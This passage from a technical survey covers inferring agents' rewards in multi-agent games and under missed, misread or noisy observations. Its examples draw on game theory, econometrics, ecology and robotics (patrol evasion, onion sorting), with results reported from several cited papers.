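The game of chicken shows how much this leaves open. Two drivers approach a junction. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. Suppose the observer always sees driver 1 swerve and driver 2 go straight, which is an equilibrium. For driver 1, the condition requires only that swerving is at least as good as going straight when driver 2 goes straight. It places no limit on driver 1's rewards when driver 2 swerves.

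Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a method to this game that infers one agent's reward at a time and treats the other agents as part of the environment. For driver 1 it inferred a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever driver 2 did. For driver 2 it inferred −0.233 and 0.267. These rewards reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly, but they remove the conflict from the game, since driver 1 prefers swerving and driver 2 prefers going straight. If driver 1 later met someone who always swerved, it would go straight under its true reward but swerve under the inferred one.

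Freihaut and Ramponi prove that no method for choosing from this set avoids the problem. Whichever non-constant feasible reward a method picks, there is a game in which agents trained on that reward can settle on a new equilibrium where, under the true rewards, some agent could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating. Here γ is the discount factor, and this is the highest order possible when rewards per round are bounded. They also suggest a stricter definition, under which a feasible reward must explain every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out many more rewards, but a team usually settles on only one equilibrium, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general.

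Assuming exact equilibrium also makes the inference fragile. If a teammate always picks A, A is at least as good as B. But if it picks B one time in a million, the two must be exactly equal, because an agent that chooses perfectly never picks a worse option. No finite record can distinguish never picking B from almost never picking it. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that the feasible set can be impossible to learn from samples.

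They offer two ways out. The observer can assume that agents pick every option they use with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 rounds without a single B are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the teammate never picks it. Alternatively, the observer can allow each agent to fall short of its best response by up to α. The number of observations needed is then of order

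(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

where n is the number of options per player, ε the error allowed in the set and δ the allowed probability of failure. Halving α therefore doubles the number of observations. Both results tell the observer how much data it takes to learn the set accurately, but the set itself stays as large as before.

### What noisy choice adds

To shrink the set, the observer needs a stronger assumption about how the agents choose. One option is to assume entropy-regularised play, in which every agent follows the Boltzmann rule given what the others do, producing a quantal response equilibrium. Since every agent sometimes tries every option, the record covers situations that a Nash equilibrium might never reach. In simple simulated games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from such play created no new equilibria without randomness and correlated much better with the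 true rewards.

The record still reveals only an average. If there is only one state, and the partner picks option b with probability ν(b), then

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β Σ ν(b) [R(A, b) − R(B, b)],

where the sum runs over the partner's options. Suppose β = 1, the partner picks A half the time, and the teammate picks A 73% of the time. A is then better by 1 on average. It may be better by 1 whatever the partner does. Or the teammate may like to match its partner, so that A is better by 3 when the partner picks A and worse by 1 when the partner picks B. If a new partner always picked B, the teammate would pick A 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

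In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n options, the game has mn payoffs, but their behaviour provides only m + n − 2 equations. With five options each, that is 8 equations for 25 payoffs, and the gap grows quickly as both players get more options. They prove that the equations determine the payoffs uniquely if the payoffs are weighted sums of d known features and the equations contain d independent constraints on the weights. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

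Freihaut and Ramponi favor entropy-regularised play partly because, they write, it leads to a unique equilibrium. That is true of zero-sum games but not of all games. Suppose two agents each get 1 for picking the same option and 0 otherwise. With β = 3, each agent picks A 93% of the time in one quantal response equilibrium, 7% of the time in another, and half the time in a third. The equation above holds at all three, so an observer can still use it to infer rewards. But even an observer who knew the rewards exactly could not tell which equilibrium a new pair would reach.

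### Do inferred rewards still work when the other players change?

Fu and colleagues asked this question in 2021. They proposed a standard called player-agnostic rationality, which an inferred reward meets if the best payoff an agent can get under it is close to the best it can get under the true reward, whatever the other players do. The rewards inferred for the game of chicken don't meet this standard.

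They also tested it in a simulated first-price auction, where the winner pays the highest bid. Four players valued the item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. After inferring player 1's reward, Fu and colleagues lowered the other players' average valuations by 1 and let everyone adapt to the new auction. Player 1's average payoffs were:

| How player 1 chose its bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
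|---|---|---|
| Using its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying its earlier bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Using a reward inferred by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Using an inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, the neural network's reward was no better than copying. The last method did almost as well as the true reward because it assumed the correct form of the reward (the item's value minus the price, if the player wins) and had to infer only the valuation. In most teams, the observer doesn't know the form of the reward in advance.

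Changing the teammate's partner can also help with the inference itself. In the matching example, seeing the teammate with a second partner who picks A at a different rate gives a second equation, which is enough to find A's advantage in each case. In tasks with several states, a new partner changes what happens after each of the teammate's actions, much as a new environment would. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that watching the teammate with two partners can identify its average reward up to a constant, if the partners affect the task differently enough. But the theorem requires the average reward to be the same with both partners, which is unlikely if the teammate cares what its partner does.

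An observer who can pay the agents can learn more about their preferences without waiting for new partners. If a teammate who prefers A to B becomes indifferent once B comes with a bonus of 1, then A was worth 1 more to them than B. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning what agents want this way. A "principal" watches them play an unknown game repeatedly, and can pay them according to what they do and send them signals. The algorithm doesn't assume that the agents play an equilibrium.

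### Own taste or concern for the partner?

Suppose a teammate has a tool that is worth 1 to it and 2 to its partner, and the teammate often hands the tool over instead of keeping it. It may simply enjoy handing things over. Or it may care about its partner, in which case it must give the partner's reward a weight of more than one half, since at one half the partner's gain of 2 would only offset the teammate's loss of 1.

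Let t be the teammate's enjoyment of the act itself, λ the weight on the partner's reward and g the partner's gain. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the log-odds of handing over the tool are t + λg − 1. If the teammate does so 73% of the time when g = 2, then t + 2λ = 2, which many combinations of t and λ satisfy. They lead to different predictions for partners who need the tool more or less:

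| Explanation | t | λ | Partner gains 0 | Partner gains 2 | Partner gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys handing things over | 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cares about the partner | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Enjoys handing things over but resents the partner | 3 | −0.5 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Two partners with different gains are therefore enough to find both t and λ if the observer knows those gains and the teammate cares equally about both partners. Usually the observer has to infer the gains from the partners' own choices, which may also reflect their concern for the teammate.

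### Watching the same agents in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to infer everyone's tastes and concern for others together. In a group of n agents, they write the reward of agent i as

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other agents. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and λᵢ is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so agents can help or harm each other only by changing the state, for example by leaving a tool within reach.

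Even if the observer knows every λ, watching a single group leaves the usual single-agent ambiguity about long-run values. By the main theorem, the observer can find every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough. Let T be the table of transition probabilities when agent i takes action a in the first group, and T' the same table for the second. For the behavior to differ enough, stacking the blocks [I − γT, I − γT'] for all actions must produce a matrix of rank 2|S| − 1, the highest possible, where |S| is the number of states. Then only constant shifts in the agent's long-run values could go unnoticed in both groups.

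The proof supposes that the observer has one agent's λ wrong and checks whether anything else could hide the mistake. The agent's long-run values can't hide it, because they can only shift by a constant. Its own intrinsic reward can't either, because the correction needed differs between the two groups. Changing the other agents' intrinsic rewards would hide the mistake in this agent's behaviour but reveal it in theirs. The argument assumes that the others' rewards vary from state to state, since concern for someone who is equally well off in every state would never affect a choice.

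The theorem doesn't require many groups. Three agents who work in pairs can form three pairs, and each agent then has two partners. In practice, though, the rank condition is hard to check, so Villin and Dimitrakakis turn to Bayesian inference and offer two methods:

- The direct method computes the quantal response equilibrium that each candidate set of rewards would produce in every group, and then how probable that equilibrium makes the observed choices.
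- The two-step method first estimates the policies in each group from the record. It then favors rewards under which those policies are close to optimal, so it never has to compute an equilibrium. The better of two versions measures how far each agent's policy is from a Boltzmann response to the others.

The first test used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents formed four different groups, and each method received 200 records of 1,000 steps in total. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the two-step method's error for altruism was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one. Its error for intrinsic rewards was about seven times larger with one group than with four. The direct method did surprisingly well with only one group, with an error for altruism of 0.059, compared with 0.040 with four. One likely reason is that the simulated agents followed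 exactly the choice rule that this method assumes. In four-player games the direct method did worse as the amount of data grew, and in the three-player games it took 6,200 seconds on average, compared with 384 for the two-step method, as Villin and Dimitrakakis report in an appendix.

They also ran two existing methods, adapted to the same model of altruism. One was Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL), from Haynam, Khoja and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025). It learns the value of each of an agent's actions, averaged over what the others do. In that paper's tests, MAMQL often did two to five times better than earlier methods, but its equations constrain only the average reward. Its error for altruism in the random games was 0.855. The other method, a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from 2019, had an error of 3.313, far worse than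 guessing. Both methods had data from only one group, although they were given the true β.

### When a helpful agent does harm

The second test used a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs worked at a time. The first chef's intrinsic reward came from delivering soup, the second's from cooking and delivering it, and the third's from cooking it. All three were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and they could block each other from the pot. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 records, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI agent. They set the agent's altruism to various levels between −8 and 8 and compared how well the remaining chef did with how well it would have done if the agent had known the true rewards.

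| Method | Pairs observed | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three pairs, the two-step method produced agents that behaved almost correctly at every level of altruism, although its data included no altruistic chefs. With one pair, its error for altruism was about the same as MAMQL's, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the additional pairs.

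MAMQL's rewards lack this separation, and when Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the altruism of agents trained on them, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse. An altruistic agent pursues what it believes its partner wants, so the more altruistic it is, the more any mistake in that belief affects its behavior. For example, if a chef blocks the pot out of spite and the observer concludes that the chef likes standing there, an altruistic agent may help keep the pot blocked.

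These results come from simulated agents that knew each other's intrinsic rewards and had the same β, while the observer knew how the games worked. The methods also needed a reasonable prior. In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that with an almost uniform prior over rewards, estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guessing. For human teams, the most doubtful assumption is probably that each agent cares equally about everyone. A chef who passes ingredients to a friend but not to a rival has a different λ for each, so changing the chef's partner changes the quantity the observer is trying to measure.

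## What happens to the inference when choices are missed or misread?

So far, the observer has recorded every choice correctly. To see the separate effects of missing and misreading choices, suppose again that one teammate, who already knows the rewards, chooses between A and B under the Boltzmann rule, and that the observer has a very long record.

### Missed choices

Let d_A be the probability that the observer records a choice of A, and d_B the same for B. Out of n choices, the observer records about n · P(A) · d_A choices of A and n · P(B) · d_B choices of B. Dividing the first by the second and taking logs gives

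log(recorded A / recorded B) = β(R(A) − R(B)) + log(d_A / d_B).

If the two detection probabilities are equal, the last term is zero and the observer only loses data. If they differ, the last term looks like a preference. Suppose the teammate chooses A and B equally often, but the observer detects A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.45. Of 1,000 choices, the observer records about 450 of A and 225 of B. The teammate appears to choose A twice as often as B, which creates a false difference of log 2, or 0.69, in βR.

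Wildlife biologists have the same problem when they use GPS collars to find out which habitats an animal prefers, because the collars miss more positions in some habitats than in others. According to *Resolving issues of imprecise and habitat-biased locations in ecological analyses* (2010), studies on land report non-random losses of up to 37%. *Removing GPS-collar Bias in Habitat-selection Studies* (Frair, Nielsen and colleagues, 2004) tested two corrections for this bias. Both fixed all the biased estimates when the collars recorded a position every six hours, and at least 80% of them when they recorded one every hour.

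An observer who knows the detection probabilities can divide each option's count by its detection probability, which gives 450 / 0.9 = 500 for A and 225 / 0.45 = 500 for B. An observer who knows only that there were 1,000 rounds can work out that 325 choices are missing. If the missing choices were all B, the teammate chose A 45% of the time, and if they were all A, 77.5%. That range includes an even split, so the observer can't infer a preference from the record.

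Unequal detection does less harm when the observer compares situations. Suppose the teammate picks A 50% of the time in the morning and 73% in the afternoon, when there is a queue for B. With the same detection probabilities as before, the recorded shares are 67% and 84%. Both are too high, but the log-odds still rise by 1 because the error in log-odds is 0.69 each time. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) explains that this works if the chance of being recorded depends only on the choice. If the queue also blocks the observer's view of B, the change in detection looks like a change in preference.

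Economists use this result when they survey extra people who made a rare choice. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, show that under the Boltzmann rule (also called multinomial logit) such sampling shifts only the constant in each option's value, by the log of the sampling probability. The estimated weights on things that vary, such as price and travel time, remain correct.

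The result doesn't extend to every choice rule. In one test, Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 Swiss travellers choosing between a car, an ordinary train and a planned high-speed train. The car and the ordinary train were closer substitutes for each other than the Boltzmann rule allows. Train users made up 13.4% of the population but 60% of each sample, and the standard method got most of the weights wrong. A method that estimated the sampling probabilities together with the preferences corrected the weights. It also separated the car's constant from its sampling probability, which is impossible under the Boltzmann rule. For the high-speed train, which had no close substitute in the model, it could estimate only the sum of the two. The method also relied on knowing how the options were related.

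### Misread choices

A confusion matrix describes how an observer misreads choices. It has a column for each true choice and a row for each recorded one, and each entry is the probability of that recording given that choice. If p lists the true choice probabilities and C is the matrix, the recorded frequencies are q = Cp. With two options and the same error rate ε for both, this becomes

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

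where p and q are now the true and recorded shares of A. If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the observer records A 74% of the time. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.05, so the teammate's preference looks weaker than it is.

A single misreading can move the recorded shares away from one half, as it did in the record A, A, B, A. Over a long record, though, misreadings move the shares towards one half if A is misread as B at the same rate as B is misread as A.

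Misread choices distort estimates of strong preferences most. A teammate who picks A 99% of the time appears to pick it 89% of the time, and the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.1. At this error rate, the recorded log-odds can't exceed 2.2, however strong the preference. The earlier method of comparing reward gaps to cancel out β therefore no longer works. If one gap is 3.3 times as large as another (4.6 versus 1.39), it appears only twice as large in the record.

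An observer who knows ε can reverse the calculation:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This correction works unless ε is exactly one half, when the record is random whatever the teammate chose. But dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies random variation in the record. If a teammate picks A 80% of the time, the observer needs nearly twice as many choices at ε = 0.1, and almost 40 times as many at ε = 0.4, to match the accuracy of perfect recording.

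With more options, the observer needs the matrix to be invertible, which means that no two different sets of true choice probabilities produce the same recorded frequencies. If options B and C look identical on camera, the matrix is not invertible, and the observer can recover only their combined share. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) applies this kind of inversion to people's comparisons between pairs of options that they see only through imperfect observations. A learner that knows how the options produce those observations can recover how people choose between observations, but the rewards may remain ambiguous. In one example with three options, the learner can end up choosing the worst one.

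### When the error rates are unknown

Suppose an observer records A 74% of the time but doesn't know ε. The true share could be 74% with no errors, 80% with ε = 0.1 or 98% with ε = 0.25. If errors are more common for one option than for the other, the ambiguity is worse. Let α₀ be the probability of recording A when the teammate chose B, and α₁ the probability of recording B when the teammate chose A. Then

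q = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)p,

and a recorded share of 74% is consistent with any true share at all.

Observing choices under different conditions can help. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, estimated error rates and preferences from the same data. If the price of A varies widely, a correct record would show the teammate almost never choosing A at very high prices and almost always choosing it at very low ones. With misreadings, the recorded share instead levels off at α₀ for high prices and 1 − α₁ for low prices, which gives the observer both error rates. If prices never reach such extremes, the estimates depend more on the assumed choice rule.

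The method also requires α₀ + α₁ to be less than 1. Without this condition, it could not distinguish a teammate who prefers A and whose choices are mostly recorded correctly from one who prefers B and whose choices are mostly recorded wrongly.

Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, reports that in simulations, errors in as few as 2% of records significantly biased the estimates. A US household survey wrongly recorded an estimated 6% of people who had stayed in their jobs as having changed jobs, and an estimated 31% of job changers as having stayed. A method that did not assume a particular choice rule gave estimates of 4% and 40%.

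Errors as uneven as these can reverse the apparent preference. With α₀ = 0.06 and α₁ = 0.31, a teammate who picks A 60% of the time appears to pick it only 44% of the time. Misread choices also distort comparisons between situations, which missed choices do not. Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, describe how far the observed effect of a change in circumstances falls short of the true one. If the errors don't depend on the circumstances, the shortfall is proportional to α₀ + α₁, so at these rates a true rise of 10 percentage points appears as 6.3.

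Even without assuming a choice rule, the observer can put limits on the true shares. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, assume that some circumstance changes people's choices without changing the error rates, and that α₀ + α₁ is at most 1. The recorded share of A then can't fall below α₀ or rise above 1 − α₁ under any condition. If q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest recorded shares, the true share p under a condition with recorded share q satisfies

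(q − q_min) / (1 − q_min) ≤ p ≤ q / q_max.

Suppose an observer records the teammate's choices at three different prices for A:

| Price of A | Recorded share of A | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0–25% |
| Medium | 50% | 37.5–62.5% |
| Low | 80% | 75–100% |

The observer can conclude that the teammate prefers B at the high price and A at the low one, but can't tell which it prefers at the medium price. These limits hold only if the error rates stay the same. Mondal and Wang note that people may hide their use of food stamps out of shame, and that misreporting rates in surveys range from 23% to 50%.

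### Repeated and independent observation

Another way to learn the error rates is to observe the same thing more than once. Ecologists do this because a pond where nobody hears a toad may still have toads. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, use repeated visits to separate absence from non-detection. Let ψ be the probability that a pond has toads and d the probability of hearing them on one visit if they are there. A pond where volunteers hear toads on the second and fourth of five visits must have toads, and that record has probability

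ψ(1 − d)d(1 − d)d(1 − d).

Five silent visits have two possible explanations, so their probability is

ψ(1 − d)⁵ + (1 − ψ).

We can use the ponds where volunteers heard toads at least once to estimate how often a visit misses them, and then how many of the silent ponds probably have toads. If a visit to a pond with toads has a 30% chance of detecting them (d = 0.3), five visits will all miss them 17% of the time. In Maryland, volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), and MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that 49% had them, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. In simulations, five visits generally gave reasonable estimates when d was at least 0.3, but with two visits d had to be at least 0.5.

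A teammate's choice usually happens only once, so a second observer has to take the place of a second visit. Suppose two observers record 60 and 50 choices of A, with 40 in common. The first recorded 40 of the second's 50, so its detection probability is about 0.8. The second recorded 40 of the first's 60, or about 0.67. If the first observer's 60 choices are 80% of the total, there were about 75. Between them the observers recorded 70, so both missed about 5. They also have to do this separately for B:

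| Option | First observer | Second observer | In both records | First observer's detection | Second observer's detection | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 75 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 75 |

The teammate probably chose A and B equally often, but each observer recorded twice as many choices of A as of B. Simply combining their records would still have given 70 choices of A and 45 of B.

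The calculation assumes that the observers miss choices independently and can tell which records refer to the same choice. If a crowd sometimes blocks both views, the overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate too low. For example, the records would look the same if there had been 100 choices of A, with 25 hidden from both observers. If the observers watch different parts of the room, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Independence also fails when some choices are easier to see than others, even if the observers never influence each other. For example, pooling A and B in the table gives an estimate of 135 choices instead of 150. MacKenzie and colleagues left this kind of variation, when its source is unknown, for later work.

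Two observers can also help with misreadings. If each misreads choices independently at the same rate ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so disagreement on 18% of choices implies an error rate of 10% (or 90%, if both are usually wrong). If error rates differ between observers and between options, two observers aren't enough, but three can be if their errors are independent and each observer's records are informative. The inference is harder when observers miss some choices and also record others that never happened. The toad calculation assumes there are no such false detections, and Miller and colleagues (2011) point out in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that ecologists had paid less attention to false detections than to missed ones.

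### Misreadings and slips

A teammate may also intend to choose A and pick B by accident. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this noise in an agent's behaviour from noise in the observer's measurements. The two are hard to tell apart from a single record of choices. If the teammate slips with probability s and the observer misreads with probability m, the record differs from the intention with probability s + m − 2sm. A 5% slip rate and a 10% misreading rate therefore look the same as a 14% misreading rate and no slips.

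It matters whether the teammate slipped or the observer misread the choice, because a slip changes what happens, while a misreading changes only the record. A second observer can help distinguish them, since both observers will usually see a slip but rarely make the same misreading. The teammate may also reveal a slip by going back to correct it.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied slips in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player's intended move flips with probability ε, and both players see the moves that result. If a player thought beforehand that its partner would intend to cooperate with probability p, then after seeing a defection the probability that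 the partner meant to cooperate is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

The probability of a slip is more than one half only if p > 1 − ε. The rarer slips are, the surer a player must have been of its partner's good intentions to judge a defection a probable slip. At ε = 0.1, a player that was 95% sure beforehand should put the probability of a slip at 68%, while one that was 80% sure should put it at 31%.

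Mahadew and Shock compared agents that infer intentions in this way with agents that take every move at face value. Over 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, pairs of intention-inferring agents both cooperated in 80% of rounds at a noise level (ε) of 0.05, 60% at 0.10 and 25% at 0.15. They cooperated more than the face-value agents at 0.05, but scored worse at 0.15.

The collapse came from agents retaliating against slips they mistook for hostility. The partner correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates too, and each round of retaliation lowers the agents' expectations of each other. The agents could still usually recognise slips. Even at ε = 0.15, a partner that meant to cooperate throughout a five-round window would look forgivable 97% of the time, and one that meant to defect throughout would look forgivable only 3% of the time.

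No such collapse occurred against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. Inferring intentions helped, though the gain was small in the tuning runs. At ε = 0.10, with the settings later chosen for the main experiment, the agent that inferred intentions reached mutual cooperation in 63% of rounds and the face-value agent in 57%, but both scored 2.57 per round. Both kinds of agent learned to exploit win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that changes its move after a bad result, though the more forgiving agent did so more slowly. The advantage of inferring intentions also largely disappeared in the stag hunt, a game where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator.

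The intention-inferring agents were told the true slip rate, ε, and the face-value agents were not. Mahadew and Shock argue that the ability to represent intentions matters more than this information, but they leave a fuller comparison with a simpler agent that knows ε to future work. An observer who has to estimate ε from the teammate's choices would also have to distinguish slips from misreadings.

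A choice can look like a mistake because the data omit something the person knew. For example, a doctor may base a treatment on something seen at the bedside but not recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions look optimal. They apply the method to simulated cancer treatment and real intensive-care data. A small change makes missing information a plausible explanation, but doesn't prove that anything was missing.

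## Which methods work with incomplete or noisy observation, and how well?

The corrections so far apply to simple counts of A and B. A robot that learns by watching has a harder task, because it must follow a person or another robot through a sequence of states and actions. Parts of that sequence are out of view, and the robot's sensors sometimes misread the rest. Researchers have developed several methods for this case, which differ mainly in how much the observer must know about its sensors.

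### Using only the visible parts

In 2014, Bogert and Doshi studied a robot that has to slip past a patrol. It hides from the patrolling robot, so it sees the patroller only some of the time, and it has to learn the patroller's habits well enough to reach a goal without being spotted. They built on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which describes each trajectory T by how often certain features occur in it, such as moves forward, f₁(T), and turns, f₂(T). It then assumes that

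P(T) ∝ exp(θ₁f₁(T) + θ₂f₂(T)),

where the weights θ act as rewards. The observer adjusts the weights until the predicted average counts match the observed ones. For a single choice between A and B, this is the Boltzmann rule again. If the only feature is choosing A, a teammate who picks A 73% of the time gets a weight of 1.

The simplest way to deal with hidden stretches is to leave them out, as Bogert and Doshi did. The observer then has to leave them out of its predictions too. If a patroller always turns around out of sight, an observer that compares the turns it saw with the turns it predicts for the whole route will wrongly conclude that the patroller avoids turning. Comparing only the visible stretches removes this error but ignores any clues about what happened in between. The method also assumes that everything the observer does see is correct.

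### Filling in the hidden parts

A missed choice often has effects that the observer can see later. In the earlier example, A leaves the teammate fresh and B leaves it tired. If the observer misses a choice but sees that the teammate is tired in the next round, the choice must have been B. This works even if the observer misses B more often than A, which would bias a simple count of the observed choices.

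Expectation maximisation (EM) uses such clues systematically. Bogert, Doshi and two colleagues applied it to inverse reinforcement learning with hidden data in 2016. The observer starts with a guess at the rewards and repeats two steps until the rewards stop changing:

1. Using the current rewards, work out how probable each way of filling the gaps is, and average the feature counts over all of them.
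2. Refit the rewards to those averages.

Filling in missing choices with expectation-maximization (EM) doesn't improve the estimate when nothing links one choice to the next. For example, say an observer records 60 choices of A and 20 of B, and knows it missed 20 more. If it starts by assuming an even split, it fills in 10 of each and gets 70% A. The next rounds give 74% and 74.8%, and the estimate settles at 75%, the share of A among the recorded choices. EM helps when the states before and after a gap limit what could have happened in it.

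*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) extends EM to let a robot use sound when it can't see the patroller. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading suggests where the patroller is. To infer what the patroller is doing, the robot also needs to know whether the sound is getting louder or quieter, so it fits a curve of the form k/(at² + bt + c) to the readings within each time step. An observation model then gives the probability of that curve for each possible position and action. Summing over all possible trajectories would take too long, so the robot samples them by changing one hidden state or action at a time.

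They compared this with a simpler approach that picks the position and action that best explain each sound and treats the result as a correct record. It ignores whether the patroller could have got from one position to the next. It also discards any doubt, so if a sound is only slightly more likely after action A than after action B, it records A every time.

Each approach had ten runs of up to 30 minutes with real robots. The robot reached its goal unseen seven times with EM, four times with the simpler approach and once when it set off at a random moment. With so few runs, the difference between seven and four could easily be luck, but EM also did better in simulations as the noise increased. Combining sensors helped too. A robot that used a range finder when the patroller was in view and a microphone when it wasn't did better than one that ignored the sound.

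### Averaging over the hidden parts

Suresh and Doshi object that EM tends to be slow and can get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. Their alternative, marginal MAP, looks directly for the most probable rewards given the visible record. "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, and "marginal" refers to summing over whatever is hidden. The objective is

θ\* = argmax P(θ) ∏ Σ P(Y, Z | θ),

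where P(θ) is the prior probability of the reward weights, Y is the visible part of a demonstration and Z a possible hidden part. The sum runs over hidden parts and the product over demonstrations. Because the sensor is noisy, P(Y, Z | θ) is itself a sum over all sequences of true states and actions. Each sequence contributes the product of three kinds of probability:

- the probability of each action, from the Boltzmann rule
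- the probability of each next state, from the known decision process
- the probability of each sensor reading given the true state and action, from the sensor model

When choices between A and B are independent, this reduces to the correction for misreadings from the previous section. An unobserved choice has probability P(A) + P(B) = 1, so it drops out of the calculation.

Like marginal MAP, EM looks for rewards that make the visible record probable. Marginal MAP adds a prior and improves the weights by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving them in the direction that increases the objective fastest. To limit the number of sequences it must sum over, it searches forward from the start of each gap and backward from its end for sequences that connect the two. It also saves time by reusing an earlier gradient when a small change in the weights leaves the same policy optimal.

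Suresh and Doshi compared marginal MAP with an EM method that used the same sensor model. They measured the value lost, summed over all states, by following the inferred policy instead of the expert's. In the toy problem, a drone watches a fugitive cross a 4 × 4 grid, partly under forest cover, and has to infer which square is the goal and which squares the fugitive avoids. When the fugitive reaches the goal, the drone has a 30% chance of placing the fugitive in a neighbouring square. Suresh and Doshi hid between 10% and 40% of the trajectory, and in separate tests with nothing hidden they raised the noise from 20% to 45%. Marginal MAP lost much less value than EM, and its losses grew more slowly as the hidden share or the noise increased, though EM was slightly faster.

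On the onion line, which has 144 states and five actions, marginal MAP was more than ten times faster as well as more accurate. The robot learned from 12 recordings of a human sorter, with an average of four hidden states each and an estimated error rate of about 30%. It then sorted 50 artificial onions with each method's policy:

| Result | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
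| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the line | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the line | 7 | 9 |
| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 62% |
| Share of blemished onions that were binned | 77% | 64% |

Marginal MAP made 9 mistakes and EM made 19. Some of these mistakes may be unrelated to the inferred preferences, because the robot also used its camera to judge the onions it was sorting.

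Inference is harder when several agents react to each other, because the observer has to infer all their hidden movements at once. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium in which each responds to the current state. Their method looks for the costs (negative rewards) and starting position whose equilibrium trajectory makes the sensor readings most probable. In their driving example, one car guides another into a lane over 40 time steps. The observer gets noisy readings of both cars' positions and headings, but not their speeds, and gets no readings at all from step 11 to step 19.

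Li and colleagues report that their method converges reliably and is more robust than one that assumes the agents fix all their moves at the start. The same costs can produce very different trajectories depending on whether agents fix their moves at the start or adjust them as they go, so an observer who makes the wrong assumption may infer the wrong costs even with a good sensor. They also show that several separate sets of costs can fit equally well, and they discuss adding a preference for some costs over others to choose among them.

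### Do noisy choices fit any preference at all?

All of these methods assume that the teammate is pursuing some reward. Economists have a test for whether this is plausible, which requires neither the Boltzmann rule nor a list of features. It applies when the teammate chooses quantities under a budget and the prices vary. Suppose the teammate has 4 hours in each round to spend on units of A and B:

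| Round | Hours per unit of A | Hours per unit of B | Choice | Hours needed for the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 units of B | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 units of A | 2 |

In round 1, the teammate could have produced 2 units of A and still had 2 hours left, so it must prefer 2 units of B to 2 units of A. In round 2, it could have produced 2 units of B with 2 hours left, so it must have the opposite preference. If more of either is always better, no preference fits both choices.

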